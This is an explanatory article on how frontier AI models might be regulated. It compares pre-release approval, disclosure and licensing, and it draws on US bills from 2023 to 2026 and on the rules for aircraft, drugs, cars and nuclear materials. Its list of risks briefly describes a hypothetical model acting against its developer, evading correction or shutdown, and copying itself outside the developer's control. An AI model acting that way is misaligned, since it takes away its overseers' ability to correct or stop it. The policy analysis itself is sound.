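# Safety approval before release or disclosure: how frontier AI models should be regulated

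## Approval, disclosure and the steps between them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Frontier AI regulation covers the laws, and the many proposed laws, on how companies build, test and release these models. Much of the argument is about release, when a company makes a model available to people outside it. Some people want an outside authority to examine and approve each of the most capable models before release, as authorities do with new aircraft and medicines. Others want developers to publish their tests, safeguards and incidents but make the release decision themselves. Many of the bills that members of the US Congress have proposed fall between these two positions.

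"Most capable" is too vague for a statute. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper whose 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, defines a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to put public safety at severe risk. A foundation model learns from broad data and adapts to many tasks, so a narrow model that only designs toxic molecules falls outside the definition, however harmful its output. The word "could" matters because many precautions have to be taken before anyone knows what the model can do. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that the definition was still not precise enough for a regulator.

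Legislators have mostly defined frontier models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ operations. This measure is attractive because a developer can count operations before it knows anything about the model's behaviour. But better data and new algorithms also produce top performance, as Anderljung and colleagues pointed out, so the count is only a rough guide to danger.

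### From training to release

Training a frontier model can take several months. Developers commonly save copies during this time so they can test the model before training ends. Paid testers then try it and staff start to work with it, so development and use overlap. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote in June 2026 that AI models now produce most of the code at major AI companies (Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*). A model can do a great deal of work inside the company, and can be stolen, before its public release.

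A developer can release a model in a chatbot or sell access through an interface that other companies' software calls, and in both cases it can later switch the model off. It can also release the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, but these are practically impossible to take back. Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted copies on several websites.

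Under the FRONTIER Act, to release or "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. This does not cover internal use or lending the model to an outside evaluator.

In the United States the developer decides all of this. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that the company had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 after training it, while also deciding what standards the model should meet (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). A year later *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for an approval system, observed that any American firm could legally train a model of any size at any level of risk. Some states have since passed disclosure laws, but developers still need no permission to release a model. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme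 in which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits.

### What approval and disclosure mean

People often say "an FDA for AI", after the US Food and Drug Administration, without saying which of the FDA's activities they mean. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the agency, gives an exact definition of approval regulation in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Under this definition, the regulator requires a firm to experiment with a new product before marketing it, then uses the data from those experiments to decide whether the firm may sell all or part of the product.

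An approval rule needs both a gate and evidence. Many governments require a fee or a completed form before a business may open, which gives them a gate but no evidence. The FDA gets evidence by inspecting food, but it does not generally keep new foods off the market until it has reviewed them. Linking the two also gives a firm a reason to run more experiments than it otherwise would, because the regulator probably sets a higher bar than the firm would set for itself. An approval rule for AI therefore prohibits a developer from releasing a model until an authority has seen test evidence and approved the release.

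Disclosure is a duty to publish or report tests, safeguards and incidents. The developer still decides whether to release the model. Many writers call this transparency. It works indirectly, through how other people use the information. Researchers can check the tests, customers can choose another developer, and legislators can write better laws. A developer that published an alarming test result and released the model the next day would have fully met a pure disclosure duty, though it might still face liability, the duty to pay for harm after it has happened.

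### Seven steps, from loosest to strictest

| Step | Who decides on release | On what evidence | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | The developer | Whatever tests it chooses to run or allow | The model goes out, tested or not |
| Published reports | The developer | Its own tests, in a form outsiders can read | The model goes out; missing reports break the law |
| Outside audit | The developer | An auditor's view of the developer's rules and conduct | The model goes out; a missing audit breaks the law |
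| Mandatory evaluation | The developer, after the test | An outside body's tests of the model | Release waits for the test, then goes ahead whatever the result |
| Power to block after release | The developer at first; an authority or court can overrule it | Tests, incident reports, other signs of danger | The model stays available |
| Approval before release | The authority | Tests that the authority requires | The model stays unreleased |
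| Licence to train | The authority, before the model exists | Plans, forecasts of capability, security measures | Training does not start |

The steps differ most in the last column. If the authority does nothing, a model stays in use under a power to block but remains unreleased under an approval requirement. The burden of persuasion also shifts from the authority, which must show danger to block a model, to the developer, which must show safety to get approval. For example, under the draft bill that Anthropic sent to members of Congress, the Commerce Department could halt a model only by asking a federal judge to do it, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

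The FRONTIER Act would require two kinds of outside audit. Every year, each large developer would have to hire an auditor to check whether it had followed its own published safety framework, and neither could have a financial interest in the other beyond the fee. A company with an undemanding framework could pass this audit. For developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, a licensed verification organisation would also judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate. To find them adequate, it would have to conclude that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a judgement about society that auditors do not usually have to make.

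Some bills are hard to classify, such as the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) described a ban on deployment until a model meets the bill's safety criteria, which is approval. MacKenzie, in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, described a duty to submit systems for testing before deployment, with penalties for developers that refuse, which sounds more like mandatory evaluation. A model that did badly on the tests could be deployed under the second description but not the first.

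A deadline can also turn an approval requirement into a waiting period. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026, would have the National Security Agency (NSA) review covered models before release. The agency would get 30 days, with a possible 30 more, and release would generally depend on the developer carrying out its recommendations. But MeriTalk reported that the developer could go ahead if the government failed to finish in time. The bill would therefore require approval in practice only if the NSA had enough staff to finish its reviews on time. Otherwise, developers would just have to wait about two months.

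A licence to train differs from the other options because there is no model to test yet. *Certified Safe* proposes that a developer planning a training run above a compute threshold first give the regulator details of the model, a timetable and an estimate of how its capabilities will grow. The regulator would then verify the agreed safety and security measures. The argument for starting this early is that people can steal or leak a model before its release, and that internal use can itself do harm. As a precedent, Anderljung and colleagues cite the US Federal Select Agent Program, under which most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the government, undergo security assessments and accept inspections, whether or not they mean to sell anything. The strictest current proposal of this kind for AI is the Ban Superintelligence Act, a Democratic bill. According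 to The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison*, a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would license laboratories and authorise advanced development, and the worst violations would carry prison sentences of up to 20 years.

A legislature can combine several steps. Drug regulators, for example, keep collecting reports of harm after they approve a medicine, and can withdraw it. Carpenter notes that approval commonly coexists with liability and other rules.

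### The risks in question

Few of these proposals are meant to cover every risk from AI. Amodei listed four risks that compulsory tests should examine, and most current proposals draw on the same list.

- Biological weapons: a model could give people the help they lack to make and release a dangerous pathogen.
- Cyberattack: a model could find and exploit weaknesses in software well enough to disrupt banks, power grids or hospitals.
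- Loss of control: a model could act against its developer's wishes and evade attempts to correct it or shut it down.
- Automated AI research: a model could do the work of improving AI, so that the other dangers arrive sooner than anyone has prepared for.

Automated research fits awkwardly with the rest because it speeds up harm without being a harm in itself. The bills define catastrophe by casualty figures, which are hard to attach to automated research. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The routes to that harm include help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons, serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and escape from control,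 but not automated research. Anthropic's draft bill uses similar figures and, as Baker Botts describes it, would also leave automated research out of the grounds for blocking a model. The Gottheimer–Lawler review would cover weapons and cyber threats.

The FRONTIER Act also excludes information that is already public in a substantially similar form. This follows Anderljung and colleagues' idea that a capability counts as dangerous only if access to the model significantly raises the risk compared with a world without the model. An evaluator would have to measure how much the model raises the risk, which is harder than checking whether it can provide the information.

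### The debate from 2023 to 2026

The Senate hearing of 16 May 2023 put licensing on the agenda. Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He also wanted independent audits and tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself outside its developer's control. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, asked for a safety review like the FDA's before any widespread deployment, and for a monitoring agency that could recall products. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular high-risk uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency, though when Senator Lindsey Graham pressed her on licences, she conceded that some tools might need one.

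These witnesses disagreed about what should trigger scrutiny. Altman favored a model's capability, Marcus the number of people a product would reach (he mentioned a hundred million), and Montgomery how the technology is used. Altman also told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licensing scheme was not meant for what models could do at the time. The law firm Pillsbury reported that some senators from both parties supported a federal agency.

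After the hearing, Anderljung and colleagues described three levels of enforcement and the conditions for using the strictest. At the lowest level, companies certify themselves, which the researchers thought was probably insufficient for frontier models. At the next, a supervisory authority sets binding standards and punishes violations after the fact with fines, public naming or exclusion from the market. At the highest, the government requires a licence in advance. The researchers held that licensing is "only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities", where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. They thought licensing the models of 2023 might impose burdens out of proportion to the risk.

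The paper also distinguishes a licence to deploy from a licence to develop, and argues that the first alone might not be enough for models capable of large-scale harm, because a model can be stolen or used internally without being deployed. Either licence would first require safety standards, tests of whether models meet them, and regulators who understand the technology. A regulator that knows less than the companies it oversees is open to capture, meaning that it starts to serve them. The paper is often cited in support of licensing, but its support is conditional, and much of it is about this groundwork.

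Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a framework, published by the Office of Senator Blumenthal in September 2023, that called for an independent oversight body to license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4. To hold a licence, a company would need programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The licence would cover the company and its procedures rather than each model. In 2024 four other senators, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, proposed federal oversight of frontier hardware, development and deployment in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by the Office of Senator Reed. Their proposal was limited to the very largest models and to biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks.

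None of this produced a federal licensing law, and in 2025 efforts shifted to disclosure, mainly in the states. Amodei has given Anthropic's reasons for supporting disclosure. In 2023 and 2024 the company expected serious dangers but could not tell what form they would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law risked imposing pointless paperwork while missing the real problem. Anthropic thought disclosure would provide evidence for a better law later, and it "felt like all that was possible" politically. This is the company's own account of its lobbying, and it mixes a principled reason with a tactical one. The principled reason matches Anderljung and colleagues' worry about premature rules. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill did not follow the shift to disclosure.

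In June 2026 Amodei said that the risks had arrived and called for compulsory testing and a government power to block releases. By September, Senate negotiators wanted a blocking power too, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Members of both parties support compulsory risk frameworks for frontier developers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But the new majorities will face a Republican president, and Lau, Frame and colleagues wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that it was still unclear what form their AI legislation would take.

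## How cars, aircraft, medicines and nuclear materials are controlled

People who want frontier models to require approval often point to medicines, aircraft or cars, but these industries follow very different rules. An American carmaker can sell a new car without any agency approving its crash protection. Certifying a new aircraft design may take nine years. A company needs a licence before it can hold any plutonium.

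### Aircraft

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an aircraft's design, then the factory, then each finished aircraft. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the process into seven phases. In the first three, which are mostly paperwork, the company applies, the FAA decides which rules the design has to meet, and the two agree on how the company will show that it meets them.

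The rules that a particular aircraft design must meet are called its certification basis. These are normally the standards in force on the day the company applied, according to the FAA's current procedural rules, eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*. An application for an airliner lasts five years unless the FAA agrees at the start to a longer period. A company that runs out of time can apply again or ask for an extension, but it must accept newer standards either way. Companies therefore don't have to redesign a half-finished aircraft whenever a rule changes, but they can't rely on old rules indefinitely.

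When the rules don't adequately cover a feature of a design, the FAA writes special conditions for that product, aiming for the same level of safety as the existing rules provide. It can also accept a design that breaks a rule if something else in the design makes up for it. Both methods depend on a large body of existing rules, because the FAA needs a standard to compare the design's safety with. Over time, one-off decisions can become general rules. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates*, reported that the FAA wanted to add frequently used approvals to its standards for transport aircraft, which include airliners.

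The company next writes certification plans, which list the tests, analyses, inspections or simulations it will use for each rule. The FAA evaluates these plans and sets the criteria for passing. Because this happens before the main tests, the company can't later choose only the tests that went well.

Before the FAA tests an aircraft, the company must complete the ground inspections and tests, show that the aircraft matches the design on paper, and give the FAA a report of its own test flights. The FAA can then carry out any further flight or ground tests it considers necessary. Once the company has shown that the aircraft matches the design, it needs the FAA's permission to change the aircraft before handing it over for these tests. An aircraft with a new type of turbine engine must fly for at least 300 hours to show that it works reliably, and most others for at least 150.

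The burden of proof is on the company, which must show that it has met every applicable requirement, explain how, and sign a statement that it has done so. The FAA must then find for itself that the design complies and that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its category. If it does, the company is "entitled to" a type certificate, which approves the design, under the regulations in the eCFR. The FAA doesn't weigh whether airlines need another aircraft, or whether the new one is better than those already flying.

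Aircraft certification is the classic example of strict approval, but it relies partly on the industry to examine itself. The FAA's certification service has more than 1,300 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists, and federal law also lets the agency delegate tasks to qualified people and organisations, including employees of the manufacturer. The FAA says that delegation dates from the 1920s and multiplies the expertise available, and that the agency "has never allowed companies to police themselves". Many people doubted this account after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed. Since 2022 the FAA has required manufacturers with delegated powers to investigate and report any interference with the employees who do this work. These employees may be honest, but they have a financial interest in the company, so they aren't independent evaluators in that sense.

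According to the FAA, certifying a new type of aircraft can take five to nine years. A manufacturer that modifies an existing design can apply for an amended certificate, which typically takes three to five years. The FAA requires a new certificate only if the changes are so extensive that it would have to investigate nearly everything again.

A type certificate covers a design, but a factory could still build it badly. The manufacturer therefore needs a production certificate, which the FAA's *Production Certificates* describes as approval to manufacture duplicates of the approved design. Before issuing one, the FAA audits the company's quality system, including how it controls suppliers and handles faulty parts. The manufacturer must then test-fly nearly every aircraft it builds. Each aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate, although a company with a production certificate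 can usually get one without further evidence.

The FAA can let a manufacturer issue airworthiness certificates for its own aircraft, and can withdraw that permission. In July 2026 the FAA (2026) allowed Boeing to resume issuing them for all its 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. For several months before that, Boeing and the agency had issued them in alternate weeks while the FAA collected data on production quality. The FAA had already certified both designs, so the only question was whether the factories were building them properly.

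The FAA's control continues after the sale. The holder of a type certificate must report thirteen kinds of failure, such as engine failures and fires caused by faulty equipment, within 24 hours of determining that one has happened. If the FAA finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive. According to eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*, this is a legally enforceable rule that can require inspections, repairs or operating limits. Anyone who operates the aircraft without complying breaks the law on every flight. The FAA can therefore ground aircraft that it approved years ago and that the manufacturer no longer owns.

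### Medicines

Drug regulation starts earlier in a product's life, because testing a drug on people is itself dangerous. After laboratory and animal tests, the company files an investigational new drug application describing the human trials it proposes. The trials may start after 30 days unless the FDA puts them on hold, so the company doesn't need the FDA's explicit approval at this stage. An ethics board must also approve the trials.

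The trials come in three phases, and the FDA gives typical numbers for each.

- Phase 1, with 20 to 80 people, is mainly about safety: which side effects occur, and how the body absorbs and gets rid of the drug.
- Phase 2, with a few dozen to about 300 people, looks for signs that the drug works, often by comparing it with a placebo or another drug.
- Phase 3, with several hundred to about 3,000 people, tests the drug in different populations, at different doses and together with other drugs.

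Fewer people are at risk in the early trials, when the company knows least about the drug. The larger phase 3 trials start only if phase 2 has produced some evidence that the drug works. Before phase 3 starts, the FDA and the company try to agree on how to run those trials, according to an account of the process on file with the California Courts. As with an aircraft's certification plan, the regulator has a say in the test before anyone knows the result.

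The company pays for the trials and either runs them or hires someone else to. If the results are good enough, it submits a new drug application, which is meant to show that the drug is safe and effective for its intended use, according to Biotility, a University of Florida programme. The company must include all its studies and data, from the animal tests onwards, so it can't leave out failed trials. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether the application is fit for review. A team then evaluates the research, other staff check the label, and inspectors visit the factory. Finally, reviewers either approve the drug or send a "complete response letter" listing the specific deficiencies (Hemophilia Federation of America, *What is a Drug, as Defined by the FDA?*).

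Like an aircraft manufacturer, a drug company has to prove its case to the regulator. An aircraft must comply with a long list of technical rules, whereas a drug's benefits must outweigh its known risks, according to the FDA's *Drug Approval Process*. Many cancer drugs are too poisonous for any regulator to accept as headache pills, but the FDA approves them because untreated cancer is worse. The FDA therefore needs evidence of both benefit and harm, and it has to judge how much harm is acceptable for a particular group of patients. Approval applies to the uses on the label, although doctors in the United States may generally prescribe an approved drug for other purposes.

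A drug commonly takes ten years or more to get from the first laboratory work to approval, and patients who could benefit from it have to wait. The FDA estimates that phase 1 lasts several months, phase 2 up to two years, and phase 3 between one and four years. The agency aims to review a completely new drug within about a year of receiving the application, or eight months if the drug has priority. If it misses this target, the drug stays off the market, whereas human trials can begin if the agency lets the 30 days pass without objecting.

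The FDA's review accounts for only a small part of the cost of developing a drug. Joseph DiMasi, Henry Grabowski and Ronald Hansen estimated in 2016, using confidential data from ten companies, that each approved drug costs a company about $2.6 billion. About $1.4 billion of that is money spent, including on drugs that failed, and the rest is the return that investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited. In 2020 Olivier Wouters and colleagues used public financial reports and got a median of roughly $1 billion, again counting failures and the cost of waiting. Neither estimate shows how much of the cost is due to regulation, since a careful company would run many trials even if no law required them.

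Even a large trial can miss rare harms. Suppose that a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, and that 3,000 people take it in phase 3. The chance that none of them suffers liver failure is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 74 per cent. The trial would probably show nothing wrong, but a million later users would include about a hundred cases. For this reason companies must keep reporting harm after approval, and they have 15 days to report side effects that are both serious and unexpected. The FDA can require new studies or stronger warnings, and can withdraw its approval. (Medical devices follow separate rules, which depend on how risky the device is.)

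### Cars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the federal safety standards for cars in the United States, but it doesn't issue type approvals or certify that vehicles meet the standards, according to its *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2025). The manufacturer must use "reasonable care" in certifying its own vehicles, and it attaches a label to each one stating that it conforms to all applicable standards.

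NHTSA encourages manufacturers to run the tests described in the standards but doesn't require them to. A manufacturer could rely on computer simulations or its own tests instead. The agency has confirmed that the official test procedures are for its own checks, and that a manufacturer doesn't have to design a car so that the agency can test it that way.

Self-certification can work partly because the law requires the standards to be "practicable" and "stated in objective terms". The roof-strength standard, for example, requires the roof of an ordinary passenger car to withstand a force of three times the car's weight without giving way by more than five inches. A manufacturer and a regulator can both run that test and should get the same answer, so the regulator can check the manufacturer's certificate.

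The agency has tested compliance since 1968. It buys new cars from dealers and sends them to independent laboratories, according to *OVSC Mission*, NHTSA's description of its compliance office. This prevents a manufacturer from supplying a specially prepared car. If a car fails, the manufacturer can examine it, check the calibration of the instruments and question the laboratory staff. The agency's engineers analyse the data and may open a formal investigation. If the manufacturer still won't recall the cars, the agency makes an initial decision that they don't comply, holds a public hearing and then makes a final decision. The burden of proof is therefore on the regulator, and people can go on buying and driving the car until this process ends or the manufacturer agrees to a recall.

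A car can meet every standard and still be dangerous, for example because a part wears out too quickly. The law covers this separately, as a safety-related defect. A manufacturer that finds a defect or a breach of the standards must tell the agency within five working days. It must then notify owners and provide a remedy, usually for free. The agency can also identify a defect itself and order a recall.

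The five-day rule has a weakness. The five days start only when the manufacturer decides that a defect exists, so a company can delay its report by putting off that decision. Congress partly addressed this in 2000. Under the resulting rules, larger manufacturers send NHTSA reports every three months on deaths and injuries, consumer complaints, warranty claims and other signs of trouble. The agency can look for patterns in these reports without waiting for a company to admit a defect. Companies also risk lawsuits, since under the U.S. Code (2023) meeting a federal safety standard doesn't exempt anyone from liability at common law.

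In the European Union the same manufacturer would need approval first. It applies to the authority of one member state, such as Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority, and submits documents and vehicles that represent the new type. A technical service appointed by the authority carries out or supervises the tests. The authority also checks that the factory can keep producing cars that match the approved type. If the car and the factory pass, the authority issues an approval valid throughout the EU, and the manufacturer supplies each car with a certificate of conformity. National authorities test some cars after they go on sale. Since 2020, under a law that followed Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions tests, the European Commission has also been able to test cars itself, order recalls across the EU and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle.

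Even within the United States, "regulated like cars" can mean either self-certification or government approval before sale. Manufacturers certify for themselves that a new model meets crash safety standards, but they cannot sell it until the Environmental Protection Agency certifies that it meets limits on air pollution.

Road deaths per person are much higher in the United States than in Europe, but this is weak evidence that European type approval makes cars safer, because Americans also drive further and in heavier vehicles, and traffic laws differ. The United States and Europe are both rich and have chosen different systems for the same machine with the same dangers, so the nature of a product doesn't settle how to regulate it.

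A proposal to regulate AI models "like cars, airplanes or drugs" is therefore three or four different proposals, and someone could reasonably support one and oppose the others. Under rules like those for American cars, the developer would certify its own product against public standards, and the government would have to find a problem before it could intervene. Under rules like those for aircraft, the developer would need approval, but would be entitled to it once it had complied with the rules. Under rules like those for medicines, the developer would also have to show that the benefits were worth the risks.

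### Nuclear materials

The rules for cars, aircraft and medicines mostly cover products that companies want to sell. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are dangerous even if nobody sells them, because a thief or a government could use them to make a bomb. The law therefore controls their possession, as it does for the dangerous pathogens in the Federal Select Agent Program.

In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 prohibits people from acquiring, possessing, using or transferring "special nuclear material" without a licence. The term covers plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses civilian holders, though many states license small quantities under agreements with the commission. The government's own weapons programme is largely outside this system.

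An applicant for a nuclear materials licence must tell the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) what material it wants, how much and in what form, and where it will keep and use it and for what purpose. It must also describe its staff, equipment and safety procedures. The NRC grants the licence only if it concludes that the staff are qualified and the equipment and procedures are adequate to protect health and limit danger. The burden of proof is on the applicant, which has to persuade the NRC about itself as much as about the material, because safety depends on how the material is handled. Before a licence holder transfers material to anyone else, it must check that the recipient has a licence for that type and quantity.

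The holder then has to keep accounts, rather as a bank does. For any period, it calculates

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 35 kg. It should have 105 kg. If staff measure 104.6 kg, 0.4 kg is unaccounted for. The difference is rarely zero, even when nothing has been stolen, because instruments are imperfect and some material sticks to the inside of pipes. The plant has to estimate how large an error to expect and investigate if the difference is larger.

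Accounting for nuclear material works well for sealed fuel rods, which staff can count, and less well for liquids and powders. A plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1 per cent would have an uncertainty of 80 kg. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world, treats 8 kg as roughly enough for one bomb. At a plant this size, annual accounts alone could miss the theft of enough material for several bombs, so regulators and inspectors also use cameras and seals and take measurements more often.

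Security requirements for nuclear material become stricter as its quantity and usefulness for weapons increase. In the United States the strictest rules begin at about 2 kg of plutonium, or 5 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. They require barriers, armed guards and tight control over access. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) specifies the kind of attack a site must be able to defeat, including one helped by an employee. Its rules have long required licence holders to report a theft or loss within an hour of discovering it, compared with 24 hours for an aircraft engine failure and five working days for a defective car. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a complete revision of the NRC's regulations, so some of these details may change.

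International inspection exists mainly because a national licence is no protection if the government itself wants a bomb. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must agree to IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. Each government declares what it has and reports changes. Inspectors visit the sites, compare the records with the material, take samples, and install seals and cameras. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of material in time for other countries to react, which means within about a month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is ready to use.

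The IAEA doesn't issue licences and can't shut a plant. If its board finds that a country has broken its safeguards agreement, the board reports the country to the United Nations Security Council, which may or may not act. The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require inspections in the five countries it recognises as nuclear-weapon states, though all five have accepted some voluntarily.

Accounting for nuclear material can't find material that nobody has declared. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s despite having a safeguards agreement, and the programme's extent became clear only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, that gives inspectors more information and access to more places, and lets them take environmental samples to look for traces of undeclared work. It applies only in countries that have accepted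 it.

### The four regimes on the same questions

| Question | Aircraft (US) | Medicines (US) | Cars | Nuclear materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What needs permission? | The design, the factory and each aircraft | Human trials, then sale | US: nothing, for crash safety. EU: each new type | Possessing, using or transferring the material |
| What do examiners look at? | Whether the design meets technical rules; the factory's quality system | Trial data on benefits and harms; the label; the factory | US: cars already on sale. EU: vehicles of the new type and the factory's controls | The holder's staff, site and procedures; later, the accounts and the material |
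| Who examines? | FAA staff and delegated employees of manufacturers | FDA staff, using trials that the company ran | US: the manufacturer, then NHTSA and its contractors. EU: a national authority and its technical service | The NRC or a state; IAEA inspectors in most countries |
| Who has to prove what? | The company: that it has met the rules | The company: that benefits outweigh known risks | US: the regulator, that a car is defective or breaks a standard. EU: the manufacturer, that the type complies | The applicant: that it can hold the material safely |
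| What happens if the authority does nothing? | The aircraft stays uncertified | Trials can start after 30 days; the drug stays off the market | US: the car goes on sale. EU: it doesn't | Possession stays illegal |
| What happens afterwards? | Failure reports within 24 hours; binding directives to operators | Reports of side effects; new studies, warnings or withdrawal | Defect reports and recalls; in the US, quarterly data from larger manufacturers | Regular stocktaking, guards and inspections for as long as anyone holds the material |

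## Where AI models resemble these products and where they do not

Most arguments for approving frontier models before release rest on an analogy. Amodei compares the models with cars, aeroplanes and drugs, because a modern economy depends on all of these and a badly designed or badly operated one can kill large numbers of people. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

- These products are very useful, so it would be foolish to ban them.
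- A badly made one can kill many people.
- Buyers can't easily tell a safe one from a dangerous one.
- Society therefore checks them before anyone can buy them.
- Frontier models are also useful, potentially deadly and hard to judge.
- So an outside authority should check frontier models before release.

An analogy can't prove that frontier models should require approval, but anyone who wants approval for aircraft and not for frontier models should explain which difference between them matters.

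### Testing the premises

Few people on either side deny that frontier models are useful, but it is harder to establish that they could kill many people. Regulators of medicines and aircraft had deaths to learn from, and frontier models have no comparable record. Amodei relies instead on evidence of capability. He says Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, showed real risks to banks and critical infrastructure, and he expects biological risks to follow, perhaps soon. The lack of a record doesn't defeat the case for approval, because an authority that waited for deaths would fail to prevent them. But an approver would have much less evidence to use than the FAA, which knows how earlier aircraft crashed.

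Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, who wrote a report on the FDA as a model for AI oversight, defended the comparison in *An FDA for AI?*, an interview with Hendrix (2023). Stein said foundation models are similar to drugs, whose results doctors can see although nobody fully understands how they work inside the body. He also compared some foundation models with the FDA's riskiest class of medical devices, but was unsure whether this applied to the models of 2023 or only to later ones.

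If Stein is right, buyers certainly can't judge a frontier model, and perhaps its developer can't either. An airline that doesn't understand wing design can rely on the FAA because the FAA employs people who do. Buyers can rely on a check of a frontier model only as far as the examiners are able to assess it.

The buyer's position also differs in another way. A patient wants a safe drug and lacks the information to choose one, so a warning label helps. Someone who buys access to a model in order to attack a hospital's computers wants the harm, and a label would be an advertisement. The analogy is wrong here, but in a way that strengthens the case for outside control, since the victims have no say in the purchase. (Cars are somewhere in between, because they kill pedestrians as well as drivers.)

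The argument's weakest premise is that society checks such products before sale. American cars have all three features, but nobody approves their crash protection before they are sold. The argument also needs a reason why approval suits some dangerous products better than others, and why frontier models are among those it suits better.

### What approval needs in order to work

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examined the history of medicines and found that drug approval depends on conditions that people rarely notice because they have been in place so long. The regulator can define the product and knows which firms make it. It has tests that measure the main risks and can see whether firms run them. Firms can't easily develop and sell a drug in secret, partly because insurers generally pay only for recognised products from recognised providers. The industry is also small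 enough to monitor, and doctors help monitor it.

Frontier AI meets some of these conditions. Few companies can afford to train the largest models, and training takes so much computing power that data centre owners could notice it. Carpenter and Ezell thought this might not last, because better algorithms could let smaller organisations build dangerous models and developers could move to countries with weaker rules.

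They saw a larger problem in estimating harm. Toxicologists have studied liver damage from drugs for decades and know what it looks like, how to measure it and what usually happens next, so a drug reviewer can work with probabilities. Nobody can calculate the chance that a model will help someone cause an epidemic in the same way. That chance depends on who tries, what else they know, which other models they can use and how well the defences work.

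In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described situations in which people can list the possible events but can't attach probabilities to them, which economists now call Knightian uncertainty. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that AI is worse, because people may not be able to list the events either. Regulators ran stress tests on financial institutions before the 2008 crisis, but the tests didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. Tests that try to provoke a model into dangerous behaviour have the same weakness, since they mostly cover what somebody has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell also warn that being able to imagine the end of the world doesn't justify the strictest possible rule.

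This is a serious objection to copying the FDA, which weighs benefits against known risks, but a less serious one to approval in general. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can specify the attack that a plutonium store must withstand without knowing how likely such an attack is. An AI authority could likewise require a developer to show that its safeguards withstand a specified effort to misuse the model. The authority would still have to choose the right attack, so unimagined dangers would remain a problem.

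Carpenter and Ezell also worry about risks that spread. A drug that damages the liver harms the people who take it, but a model that finds a flaw in widely used software, or helps someone release an infectious pathogen, can harm people who have never used it, in countries that never approved it. A small trial release is therefore less reassuring than a small drug trial, because a single user could cause a disaster. Approval in a single country also protects its people less, so Carpenter and Ezell think international agreement on rules matters far more for AI than for medicines. Unlike a drug that is abandoned after failing its trials, a model can still be dangerous if its developer decides not to release it, because someone can steal it.

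Carpenter and Ezell still don't reject approval. It gives firms a reason to run more tests and lets the regulator insist on how they run them. A firm that expects to seek approval for another product also has a reason to be honest about this one. These incentives seem likely to work at least as well on AI developers, which release new models far more often than drug companies release new drugs. They are weaker once a product is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

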